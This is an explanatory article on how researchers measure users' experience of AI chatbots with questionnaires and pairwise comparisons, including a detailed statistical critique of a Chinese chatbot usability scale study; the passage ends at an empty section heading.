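# Measuring users' experience of AI conversational agents with questionnaires and comparisons

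## What it means to measure a user's experience of a chatbot

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is an AI system that people talk or write to over several turns. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the agent. The companies and researchers behind these systems mostly learn what a conversation is like for users by asking them. Participants talk to the agent, often within a scenario (a written situation with a goal to pursue), and then answer a questionnaire, or they try several agents and pick the one they preferred.

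Each question or statement in a questionnaire is called an item. For example, users might rate "The chatbot understood what I wanted" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers usually write several items for one construct, the quality they want to measure, because nobody can observe a quality such as trust directly. *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* (2024), a review of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, gives the example of trust in automation. Users answer twelve items, and the researcher adds or averages the answers into a composite score. Researchers use this score as a measure of trust, but it is hard to establish how well it represents trust.

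### Experience, usability and satisfaction

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives these three words distinct definitions, though people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it in force.

Usability is the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach those goals. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort or money used. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet the user's needs and expectations. User experience, the broadest term, means the user's "perceptions and responses that result from the use and/or anticipated use" of the system,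 including emotions and beliefs before the first message and after the last.

Suppose a woman asks a travel-booking chatbot for a weekend in Lisbon. She gets flights on the right dates (effectiveness) within four minutes (efficiency) and feels that it went about as she had hoped (satisfaction). Her user experience also includes the dread she felt when she opened the chat window, because an earlier conversation with her bank's chatbot had gone badly.

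ISO explicitly treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same travel chatbot may be highly usable for someone who flies to one city every month and nearly useless for someone arranging a trip for six people, one of whom uses a wheelchair. A usability score therefore means little unless the researcher reports who the users were and what they were trying to do. Satisfaction also depends on expectations, so people who expect little of a chatbot may be satisfied even when it doesn't help them much.

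### Why a knowledge test measures none of this

The familiar scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers give directly to the model. No user takes part, so a benchmark cannot measure how users respond to the model or whether they succeed with it. Benchmarks could still be a useful substitute if their scores predicted how well people do with the model, and two studies have tested whether they do.

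Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Working alone, the three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who could use web search or whatever else they would use at home, did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often failed to include it in their final answer. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict how well their users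 would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

The gap also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test into conversations. A strong and a weak model differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points when they answered alone, but by only 9 or 5 points, depending on the set-up, when people used them to find the answers. Across questions, the model's own accuracy correlated with its users' accuracy at only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two were repeated measurements of the same thing.

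All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The percentages are therefore dated, but the lesson about measurement is more durable. Both studies scored whether people got the right answer, which measures effectiveness, the part of usability closest to a knowledge test. Neither study's main figures measure satisfaction, and someone can be quite pleased with a conversation that left them with a wrong diagnosis. If a knowledge test predicts even effectiveness badly, there is no reason to trust it to predict satisfaction.

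### The choices in every study

Suppose a travel company has three candidate booking chatbots, A, B and C, and ninety volunteers. It has to make several decisions before the volunteers start using the chatbots.

The company has to choose what the volunteers talk about. If it gives them all the same scenario (two adults and a child, Lisbon, a weekend in March, under 900 euros), agent A can't look worse than agent B merely because its users asked for something harder. The company can also check whether the booking was right. But the volunteers aren't really going to Lisbon, so they won't mind a six a.m. departure the way people planning their own trips would. If volunteers plan their own trips instead, their requests will differ so much that the company will need many more conversations to detect a difference between the agents. With a set scenario, paying for correct results can help a little.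 Chang and colleagues paid ten cents per correct answer to give participants some reason to care.

Then there is the question of who judges. The traveller can do it, or a third-party judge can read the conversation afterwards, which is cheaper because one transcript can go to many readers. Of 20 papers on chatbots in a survey by Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, 16 used outside readers and only two asked the people who had done the talking. Finch and Choi also tried the two against each other. They took 100 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5 for overall quality, 20 conversations at each rating, and one of the authors rated them afresh. The agreement, in a statistic known as Cohen's kappa, was 0.13. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

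kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The users' ratings fall evenly into five groups, so chance alone would produce 20 matches in the 100 conversations. A kappa of 0.13 corresponds to about 30 matches, because (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125. Reducing the scale to "low" (1 or 2) and "high" (3 to 5) helps only a little, giving about 60 matches where chance would give 49.

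That comparison involved one expert and one set of old chatbots, so it cannot settle whether outsiders generally misjudge conversations or this expert was simply strict (the expert gave top marks to three conversations, the users to 20). More recent evidence also suggests that outsiders misjudge what people feel, though it comes from written posts rather than chatbot conversations. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers assigned to their own posts with the labels chosen by outside readers, both people and language models, and found kappas between 0 and 0.45.

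Outside judges are useful when the user cannot see the fault. The woman bound for Lisbon does not know that the chatbot missed a cheaper fare, but a travel agent reading the transcript might notice. Medical evaluations of language models rely heavily on outside judges. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged the models' answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The judges were most often clinicians from a single specialty, usually in panels of five or fewer.

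The company must also decide between ratings and comparisons. A volunteer can use chatbot A and give it a 4 out of 5, or use both A and B and say which was better, a judgement researchers call a pairwise comparison. The problem with ratings is that one person's 4 is another person's 3. A comparison avoids that problem but doesn't show whether either chatbot is any good, since a volunteer may prefer A to B even when both book the wrong month. Researchers have run experiments comparing the two methods.

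The timing of the ratings also matters. If volunteers rate each reply as it arrives, the company can see where the conversation went wrong, say at the fourth turn, when the chatbot forgot the child, but the constant rating makes the conversation less natural. An overall 3 at the end doesn't show the company which turn to fix, but rating once is more natural and takes in faults that no single reply reveals. Finch and Choi list repetition, inconsistency and poor memory among the faults a judge misses when looking at one reply in a fixed context.

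Last, each volunteer can try one chatbot or all three. If each tries one, the company gets thirty ratings per agent, and a few generous raters in A's group can skew the result. If everybody tries all three (a within-subject design), it gets ninety ratings per agent, and a generous rater raises the scores of all three. But earlier conversations can affect later ratings, which is called carry-over. By the third conversation people know the scenario by heart and are probably bored, so researchers vary the order. *ChatBench* addressed a similar problem when comparing people with and without a chatbot. Half the participants tried each question alone before chatting, which gave Chang and colleagues both results from the same person. Because trying alone first might change how people used the chatbot, the other half went straight to it. The 5-point gap between the two models came from participants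 who had tried alone first, and the 9-point gap came from those who had not.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If travellers reread their own booking conversation two weeks later and rate it again, the ratings should be much the same. But in a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, one participant returned after some weeks to a conversation they had rated and tried to reproduce their own answers. They gave the same rating for clarity but a different one for how well the replies fitted, and they repeated only 60% of their earlier choices between replies. This is an anecdote about one person and one conversation, but it is worth remembering when a study treats users' ratings as the truth. For questionnaires with several items, researchers also use statistics such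 as Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis to check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

Validity is how far a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Reliability does not guarantee it. Ten items about politeness may give very stable scores that are almost useless for measuring usability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Calling a questionnaire "validated" is therefore shorthand for saying that evidence supports a particular interpretation of its scores. The travel company, for example, may have good evidence that its questionnaire tracks ease of booking but none that it predicts loyalty.

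Methodologists divide the evidence into kinds:

- Content validity asks whether the items cover the whole construct. A usability questionnaire for the booking chatbot with items on speed and tone, but none on getting the dates right, fails here.
- Construct validity is the general question of whether the scores reflect the intended quality. Items about trust in the chatbot may really pick up fondness for the airline.
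- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Travellers who score high on the company's new satisfaction questionnaire should score high on an established one too.
- Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard, for instance whether satisfied customers come back to book again within six months.
- External validity is whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Students with a pretend trip in a laboratory may tell the company little about pensioners on their phones.

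*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity as the organising idea and most of the other four as evidence for or against it. Criterion validity is often the hardest to establish, because it needs a standard that people already accept. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left it out because no such standard was available. Satisfaction presents a similar difficulty. Repeat bookings are a plausible criterion for satisfaction with a travel chatbot, but people also return to one they dislike when the fares are low.

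### What researchers actually do

Seaborn (2025), in *ChatGPT and U(X)*, reviewed the research on people's experience of ChatGPT published as of December 2024 and found 58 reports covering 64 studies, with 15,759 participants. The studies measured 143 outcomes, 131 of them (92%) by self-report. Self-reports suit feelings and perceptions. But usability was the largest category of outcome, and an observer can check two of the three components in its ISO definition, effectiveness and efficiency.

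Of the 143 measures, 70 (49%) were new, 51 (36%) already existed, and 20 (14%) were modified versions of existing ones. Only 37 (26%) had been validated; 59 (41%) had not, and the reports gave no information for the other 47 (33%). Seaborn's "74% validity gap" counts measures with no reported validation status as unvalidated, so the true gap could be smaller. Of the 58 reports, 17 introduced a new instrument, and nine of those instruments had no validation. About 22% of the self-report measures had only one item, which may be too little to capture a complex quality. Establishing the reliability of a single item also takes extra work, such as asking the same people again later.

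Inconsistent measurement predates ChatGPT. *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* covers 60 papers from 2019 to 2022, which used 85 different questionnaires. About 71% of the questionnaires appeared only once, and roughly a third of the papers reported any check on the quality of their questionnaires. In the papers covered by Finch and Choi's older survey, judges rated chatbots on 21 differently named qualities, 11 of which each appeared in only one paper. Even "fluency", the most common, was rated on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. These differences make results very hard to combine across studies.

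Seaborn searched for and sorted the studies alone and left out preprints, and most of the studies that named a model used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the exact percentages may not describe later work. However, *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), a newer review of 23 studies of chatbots that suggest items such as products or films, still calls the evaluation of user experience in that field limited.

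In 21 of the 58 reports Seaborn reviewed (36%), the researchers did not say which version of ChatGPT their participants had used, and in 55 they did not say whether it was the free or the paid service. Without the version, readers cannot tell which product a satisfaction score describes. *Adoption of AI Chatbots by Users* (Lutz, Matos and Silva-Calpa, 2026), published more than a year later, describes a similar problem in several of the studies it covers, which did not make clear what kind of chatbot people had been talking to.

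## A questionnaire for ten Chinese chatbots: the Chatbot Usability Scale

Researchers can use an existing questionnaire instead of writing a new one, but if their users speak a different language, someone has to translate it and check that it still works. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, did this for the 11-item Chatbot Usability Scale (BUS-11), which Borsci and colleagues developed from a 15-item version published in 2022. Ma and colleagues followed most of the standard steps and published enough numbers for a reader to check some against others, but not all of the numbers are consistent.

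### From English to Chinese and back

Two people independently translated the items into Chinese and resolved the differences between their translations. Another translator put the result back into English so that an English speaker who knew no Chinese could compare it with the original and spot shifts in meaning. Six specialists then compared the two versions again.

At least one item seems to have changed in substance, although Ma and colleagues report that none did. The English item "The chatbot function was easily detectable" is most naturally about noticing that there is a chatbot, while the Chinese item is about finding the chatbot's functions, such as changing its language or avatar. A chatbot with a large button on the home page and a confusing menu would score well on the English item and badly on the Chinese one.

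Eight experts rated how relevant each item was to its dimension, on a scale from 1 to 4. The usual index is the share of experts who give an item a 3 or a 4. All eight experts did so for four items, and seven of the eight (0.875) did so for the other seven, so the average is (4 × 1 + 7 × 0.875) / 11 = 0.92. Ma and colleagues also report 0.92 for a stricter index, the share of items that all the experts endorsed, but this should be 4/11, or 0.36. The lower figure is not a serious problem, since a single dissenting expert is enough to exclude an item. Neither index shows that the list of items is complete, because the experts only rated the items they were given.

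### One task per chatbot

The researchers recruited participants through social media and randomly assigned each of them three of ten well-known chatbots. Each chatbot had one set task. For the shopping site Taobao, for example, participants imagined that a friend had recommended a paid membership and had to find out about the membership's benefits from the customer-service chatbot. Other tasks involved asking the travel company Ctrip's chatbot about a hotel room and asking the general-purpose chatbot Kimi about the result of a hepatitis B test. Participants filled in the questionnaire straight after each task.

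The analysis covers 438 evaluations by 214 people. The eleven items belong to five dimensions:

| Dimension | Items | Example | Mean rating (out of 5) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot's functions | 2 | "It was easy to find the chatbot" | 3.68 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the functions | 3 | "The chatbot was able to keep track of context" | 3.78 | 0.91 |
| Quality of conversation and information | 4 | "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate" | 3.58 | 0.93 |
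| Privacy and security | 1 | "I believe the chatbot informs me of any possible privacy issues" | 2.80 | – |
| Response time | 1 | "My waiting time for a response from the chatbot was short" | 4.08 | – |

Ma and colleagues don't report scores for the individual chatbots. Such scores would have been hard to interpret because each chatbot had a different task. The design is adequate for studying the questionnaire, which needs to be tested on varied experiences, but not for ranking the chatbots.

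### What Cronbach's alpha measures

The last column of the table gives Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of consistency between items. Its formula compares the spread of the total score with the spread of the separate items:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, the totals vary more and alpha moves towards 1.

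We can calculate alpha for the whole questionnaire from the published figures. The eleven item variances add up to 10.76. People's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.73, so their totals, which are eleven times as large, had a variance of about 64.5. Alpha is then 11/10 × (1 − 10.76/64.5) = 0.92, which is what Ma and colleagues report.

When the items have similar spreads, alpha depends only on their number and on the mean correlation r between pairs of items:

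alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.92 with eleven items therefore implies a mean correlation between items of about 0.51. With the same correlation, a two-item questionnaire would have an alpha of only 0.68 and a twenty-item one 0.95. Researchers can raise alpha just by adding items of the same middling quality.

A high alpha also doesn't mean that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has five items on speed and five on politeness, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and zero between the groups. The mean correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.31, which gives an alpha of 0.82. Most researchers would accept that value, although the total score adds up two unrelated qualities.

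### Factor analysis, step by step

Researchers use factor analysis to find out which items belong together. Ma and colleagues started from the correlations between nine of the eleven items, 36 pairs in all. They left out privacy and response time because each is a dimension with only one item, which has nothing to correlate with.

They first checked that the correlations were worth analysing. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and should be above about 0.6, was 0.74. Bartlett's test showed that at least some of the items were related.

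The next step is extraction. Each item contributes one unit of variance, for a total of nine. The software finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of this variance as possible, and this is the first component. It then finds another weighted sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. A component's eigenvalue is the number of units it captures. Ma and colleagues kept the three components with eigenvalues above 1, meaning those that capture more variance than a single item contributes. Together, these components captured 56.1% of the variance, or about 5 of the 9 units.

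Many sets of axes describe the same three components equally well, so the researchers rotated the axes until each item correlated strongly with one component and weakly with the other two. These correlations are called loadings. The item on finding the chatbot had a loading of 0.84, so its component accounts for 0.84², or 71%, of the variance in the answers to it. The researchers then named each group of items based on what it contained: accessibility (loadings of 0.76 and 0.84), interaction process quality (0.72 to 0.76) and information quality (0.63 to 0.74).

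This is principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but summarises the answers without modelling hidden qualities behind them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result preliminary. Finding three components does not support their suggestion that Chinese users may distinguish fewer dimensions than the original five, because they had removed two of the five before the analysis and the remaining nine items came from the other three.

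### The alphas and the factors don't fit together

The more serious problem is that the alphas and the factor results can hardly both be right. The alphas imply a mean correlation of 0.65 between the two accessibility items and 0.77 within each of the other two groups. A plain sum of k items with mean correlation r, suitably scaled, captures 1 + (k − 1) × r units of variance. The sums for the three groups would therefore capture 1.65, 2.54 and 3.31 units, which is 7.5 of the 9 units in total, or 83%. Principal components are by definition the weighted sums that capture the most variance, so they must capture at least as much, but Ma and colleagues report only 56.1%.

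If the 56.1% is correct, the mean correlation within the groups can be at most 0.34. With a correlation of 0.34, the four information items would have an alpha of about 0.67 instead of 0.93. Bartlett's statistic doesn't fit the alphas either. With 438 evaluations and correlations as high as the alphas imply, it should be about 2,500 or more, but the paper reports 628.

The two analyses may have used different data, or the paper may include a table from an earlier run. The calculation above showed that the spread of the total scores supports the overall alpha, so the error is more likely to be in the factor analysis.

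If the alpha is right, the three factors may not matter much. With a mean correlation of 0.51, a single component would explain at least 56% of the variance in all eleven items, about as much as the three reported components explain in nine. The seven items on conversation and information also correlate almost equally strongly (0.77 to 0.82) with the rest of the questionnaire. This could be a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every answer, or it could be that chatbots that are good at one thing tend to be good at the others. HUMAINE, a much larger study of people's preferences between chatbots, likewise found a single factor behind its participants' answers.

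### The missing evaluations

The analysis has 438 evaluations from 214 people, about two per person. Ma and colleagues write that each participant contributed three, which can't be true of the data they analysed, because that would make 642 evaluations, 204 more than they have. They report discarding incomplete questionnaires and those that took less than five minutes, but they don't say how many they discarded for each reason.

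The five-minute rule is questionable. In a pilot with 15 people at a Beijing company, who were presumably answering properly, the average time was 5 minutes 20 seconds, only 20 seconds above the cut-off. If honest completion times follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of one minute, the rule would remove 37% of them. The standard deviation is a guess, but the actual loss was similar, at 32%. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues put the completion time at three to four minutes, which would make the typical respondent too fast. Removing careless answers is sensible, because ticking "agree" all the way down inflates alpha, but a cut-off this close to the average also removes quick readers and people who already know what they think.

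The researchers then treated the 438 evaluations as if they had come from 438 people, although ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected Chinese users' ratings of individual chatbot replies. Predicting each rating by copying the score the same person had given to a similar reply in another kind of task produced a correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings. AI judges that assessed the reply without any information about the person reached 0.21 at best. Personal rating habits clearly matter, though the judges ran on a small language model and a stronger one might do better.

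If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, for instance, the 438 evaluations contain about as much information as 438 / (1 + 1.05 × 0.3) = 333 independent ones. This can change conclusions. Ma and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots before gave slightly higher scores than people who had not (3.64 against 3.46, p = 0.03), and took this as a sign that the scale detects real differences. If each of the 214 people counts only once, the same means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.15. Averaging each person's ratings would reduce the spread a little, so the right figure is probably in between and may well not be significant.

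The sample was also narrow. Ninety percent of the participants were 30 or younger, 93% had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half worked in health care. Only three were over 50. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for older or rural users, and they didn't test whether the scale works the same way in different groups. They also didn't give participants another usability questionnaire for comparison or have anyone complete the scale twice, so its convergent validity and stability over time remain unknown.

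### Other questionnaires

Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) did carry out those missing checks for *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, which they designed to measure how people see a voice assistant as a partner in conversation. Users place the assistant between 18 pairs of opposites, such as "Competent – Incompetent" and "Warm – Cold". The pairs form three factors: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. The researchers began with 51 pairs and 390 people, then tested the structure on 117 new people, dropped five pairs, and tested it again on another 254. Participants repeated the questionnaire after 12 weeks and again after another four, and their scores were fairly stable. As the researchers had predicted, the scores correlated with some parts of an established usability questionnaire for speech systems, but not with a measure of the general tendency to see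 human qualities in things.

The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire is closer to BUS-11 in subject but has 16 items, half of them positive ("The chatbot was easy to navigate") and half negative ("The chatbot seemed too robotic"). Someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle of the scale. On BUS-11, where every item is favourable to the chatbot, the same person gives top marks. Researchers reverse the negative answers, so that each item is worth 0 to 4 points, and convert the total to a score out of 100:

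score = ((sum of positive items − 8) + (40 − sum of negative items)) / 64 × 100

Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, gave the Chatbot Usability Scale to five experts who had spent two weeks with a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. The average answers totalled 28 for the positive items and 17 for the negative ones, so the score is (20 + 23) / 64 × 100 = 67.2. Lauer and colleagues compare this with a benchmark of 68 for chatbots. But Tawfik, Ghallab and Moustafa (2023), in *A nurse versus a chatbot*, attribute that benchmark to the System Usability Scale, an older questionnaire for any kind of system, and it is doubtful whether the same benchmark suits both questionnaires. With only five experts, whose scores ranged from 56 to 73, a shortfall of 0.8 points is not meaningful. The same experts' answers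 to a separate trust questionnaire came to only 48.8%, so people can find a chatbot fairly easy to use and still not rely on it.

The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire is the broadest of these instruments. It covers 19 constructs, including trust, enjoyment and the user's sense of working together with the agent, and comes in a long and a short version. In *Enhancing Supermarket Robot Interaction* (Nandkumar and Peternel, 2024), 16 people used 13 questions from the short version to compare two shopping assistants. The researchers' own assistant did better on all 13, significantly so on four. The short version is useful for a quick profile, but one question per construct is a noisy measure, and running 13 tests makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. The difference in performance only just passed the usual threshold, at p = 0.048.

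### When the factors change from one study to the next

Ma and colleagues have not yet checked whether their three factors reappear in new data. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a questionnaire about how people perceive a chatbot's personality, and their experience shows why it is worth doing. Their theory had seven dimensions, and the questionnaire had 90 items.

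In the first experiment, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations, and the analysis gave six interpretable factors. These included a new factor made up of manipulation and control, but not extraversion or honesty, which were both part of the theory. In the next experiment, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return, and no stable structure emerged. In a third, 135 people consulted a chatbot about suspicious emails, and the analysis gave seven factors. Conscientiousness had disappeared, a reduced form of honesty had appeared, and the items on professionalism had moved from agreeableness to service orientation.

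Dregger and colleagues blame the failure of the second experiment on its small sample, which is reasonable because factor analysis is unlikely to work with fewer people than items. Five factors recurred in the other two experiments, so the questionnaire has some value. Yet the alphas in the failed experiment were very high, at 0.97 for service orientation and 0.96 for agreeableness. If the researchers had reported only alpha, as many do, the second experiment would have looked like their best.

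### High marks for nearly everyone

Even a well-built questionnaire is of little use for comparing agents if all of them get nearly full marks. Wang and colleagues' data cover 115 people who planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of learning with AI assistants and rated 8,060 replies. They gave 84% of the replies a 4 or a 5, and the mean was 4.23. A 5 meant that the rater could not think of a better reply, so even a perfect assistant could score only 0.77 points above the mean. Raters had to pick a reason when they gave a 3 or less, which may have encouraged some to give a 4 instead.

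When most ratings cluster near the top of the scale, a study needs many of them to tell agents apart. Suppose users are unsatisfied with 16% of one agent's replies and 14% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 5,000 rated replies per agent, and more if the same people rate many replies.

People may also give high ratings despite having reservations. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CLUE, an AI interviewer that questions people right after they chat with a language model. It asks whether the model understood them, met their needs and was credible, what they thought of it in general, and what could be better. It also asks for a rating from 1 to 5, which averaged 4.58 across 1,206 sessions with six models, most of them from 2024. Another language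 model then scored what people had said in their own words as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), and their general impressions averaged 1.97.

The ratings correlated only weakly with these scores. Llama had the highest average rating (4.71) but the second-lowest score for general impressions (1.80), while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rating (4.38) and the second-highest score (2.06).

Liu and colleagues go a bit far in concluding that interviews bring out what people really think. An interviewer who asks for possible improvements will hear complaints even from contented users, and a bland answer such as "it was fine" probably counts as mediocre. The automatic scores for general impressions also agreed only moderately well with human scoring (a correlation of 0.77). Still, a chatbot rated 4.6 can clearly draw plenty of complaints, and the developer can't tell from the rating what they are about.

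Ma and colleagues' paper doesn't give scores for each chatbot, so we can't tell from it which items still distinguish between agents. Dregger and colleagues' parcel-return experiment, which used scripted chatbots with low, medium and high service orientation, gives a clue. Participants gave the low-service chatbot about 2 out of 5 on all four aspects of service, well below the others. Between medium and high, only the items on interaction quality showed a reliable difference (3.58 against 4.23). The groups had only 19 to 26 people each, so the other items may have missed real differences. Still, it seems much easier to identify a bad chatbot with a questionnaire than to distinguish a decent one from an excellent one.

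Response time has the highest mean score on BUS-11, at 4.08. The privacy item has the lowest, at 2.80. It also has the weakest correlation with the rest of the questionnaire (0.45), so it measures something the other items don't. Some participants weren't sure what it meant for a chatbot to inform them of privacy issues, so part of the low score may be due to confusion.

Complaints that people make in their own words may suggest more promising items. The people CLUE interviewed wanted shorter answers, current information and pictures. The experts in Lauer and colleagues' study were annoyed that when their description of a process was unclear, the chatbot never asked a question and filled the gaps with its own assumptions. Neither BUS-11 nor the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire has an item about that.

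## Rating each agent or comparing them: two experiments

When users give nearly every chatbot a 4 or a 5, researchers can instead ask them which of two chatbots they prefer. Whether this works better depends on the chatbots and on how people compare them. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Facebook AI, tested five methods on the same four chatbots. The chatbots are now obsolete, but the differences between the methods are still instructive.

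### Five methods, four chatbots

Paid online workers chatted with a bot while playing a character described in two sentences. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran to six messages from each side. The methods were:

- Rating replies: the worker talks to one bot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- Rating conversations: the same worker gives the bot 1 to 5 on each of these qualities at the end.
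- Comparing replies: two bots each propose a reply to every message, the worker picks one, and the conversation continues from there.
- Comparing conversations: a third-party judge reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a bot and someone else, and picks the better bot.
- Comparing self-chats: the judge does the same with conversations in which each bot talked to itself.

In the comparisons, the main question about replies was "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" For whole conversations, it was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The other two questions were which bot sounded more human and which was the interesting one, supposing that one was interesting and the other boring.

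The wordings came from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), which also introduced the method of comparing whole conversations. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings and kept those on which judges agreed most. For interest, 87% of judges gave the same answer to the "one interesting, one boring" question, but only 70% did when asked which speaker was more boring. Each wording got only about 20 answers, so chance could easily explain that gap. To catch careless judges, Li and colleagues first had each judge compare a conversation between two people with one involving a weak bot, and excluded anyone who preferred the bot. Such a check is harder with ratings, because no particular number is the right answer.

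Smith and colleagues' main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. They compared it with the same chatbot without a rule that forced it to write at least 20 tokens (roughly, words) per reply, with a version that had only 90 million parameters, and with a version trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogues. The table shows how often the main chatbot won on the preference question. For the rating methods, they repeatedly drew ratings of the two chatbots at random and counted how often the main chatbot's were higher.

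| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating conversations | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best at detecting every difference between the bots. All three kinds of comparison were far better than ratings at distinguishing long replies from short ones, presumably because the difference in length is obvious when the replies are side by side. Rating whole conversations gave the clearest result for model size. Comparing replies worked best when one of the pair was the bot without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a conversation notices nonsense more readily than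 someone reading it afterwards.

The 93% makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Smith and colleagues left out the first reply and counted a conversation as a win if the worker chose the main bot's reply in most of the other five turns. The main bot won 82% of those individual replies. If turns were independent, a bot that wins 82% of replies would win about 96% of five-reply conversations, so this way of counting raises the win rate without adding any evidence. Even 82% is well above the 70% from comparing whole conversations, so the method's lead in that column is real. Against shorter replies, however, counting individual replies gives 67% instead of 74%, which is ten points below the result for whole conversations.

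Comparisons also take longer. Smith and colleagues' workers spent an average of 5.7 hours comparing replies, or 6.0 hours comparing conversations, for each question about each pair of bots. Ratings took 4.4 hours per bot and covered all three questions. Comparing all six pairs among the four bots on every question would therefore take over 100 hours, while rating the four bots would take only 18. But compared self-chats gave steadier results for the same amount of work. When Smith and colleagues split the data into 45-minute blocks of work, the win rate had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points for compared self-chats and 14 to 16 for rated conversations. Ratings also depended heavily on the day, so the researchers had to collect them for all four bots at the same time. If a travel company rates chatbot A in March and chatbot B in June, a difference in the ratings may reflect a change in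 its volunteers.

Smith and colleagues expected the main bot to be the best, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better method. But a method can also be sensitive to something irrelevant. Workers who chose the longer replies gave reasons such as "detailed", but a long reply may only be wordy. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes the same problem in AI judges of recorded speech. One judge gave a clip nearly the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, yet in comparisons it chose the version with added silence only 7% of the time. Other judges reacted less consistently to silence, but several favoured louder clips much more strongly in comparisons than in scores.

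Comparisons aren't always more sensitive than ratings, either. In one set of chatbots, Li and colleagues found significant differences in 8 of 10 pairs with comparisons and 6 with ratings. In another set, they found significant differences in 5 of 9 pairs with ratings of how engaging the bots were, 3 with comparisons of the bots' conversations with people, and all 9 with comparisons of self-chats, in which each bot talks to itself. Self-chats take less work to collect because nobody has to talk to the bots, but they can misrepresent the conversations users would have. One bot came fourth of seven when it talked with people but lost to all the others when it talked to itself, because its self-chats quickly deteriorated.

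### First and last impressions

Some turns of a conversation affect people's overall impression more than others. Psychologists have found that people can give more weight to early information (the primacy effect) or to the most recent information (the recency effect), the latter especially when they judge immediately. Smith and colleagues tested for these effects by using workers' ratings of each reply to predict their rating of the whole conversation. Ratings of later replies were generally better predictors, which suggests a recency effect. A booking chatbot that forgets the child at the second turn and then recovers may therefore get a better final rating than one that makes the same mistake just before the end.

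Counting individual replies gives every turn the same weight, including the greeting. Workers chose the main bot's first reply over the smaller model's only 26% to 31% of the time, perhaps because the main bot was less likely to say "Hi" or "Hello" back. Leaving out the first turn raised the main bot's win rate on the preference question from 48% to 52%, which made it the winner.

Comparing replies can also hide faults that build up over several turns, because both bots continue from whichever reply the worker picked. A bot that would have gone off track by the fourth turn on its own is corrected each time the worker picks the other bot's reply.

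### How many comparisons are enough

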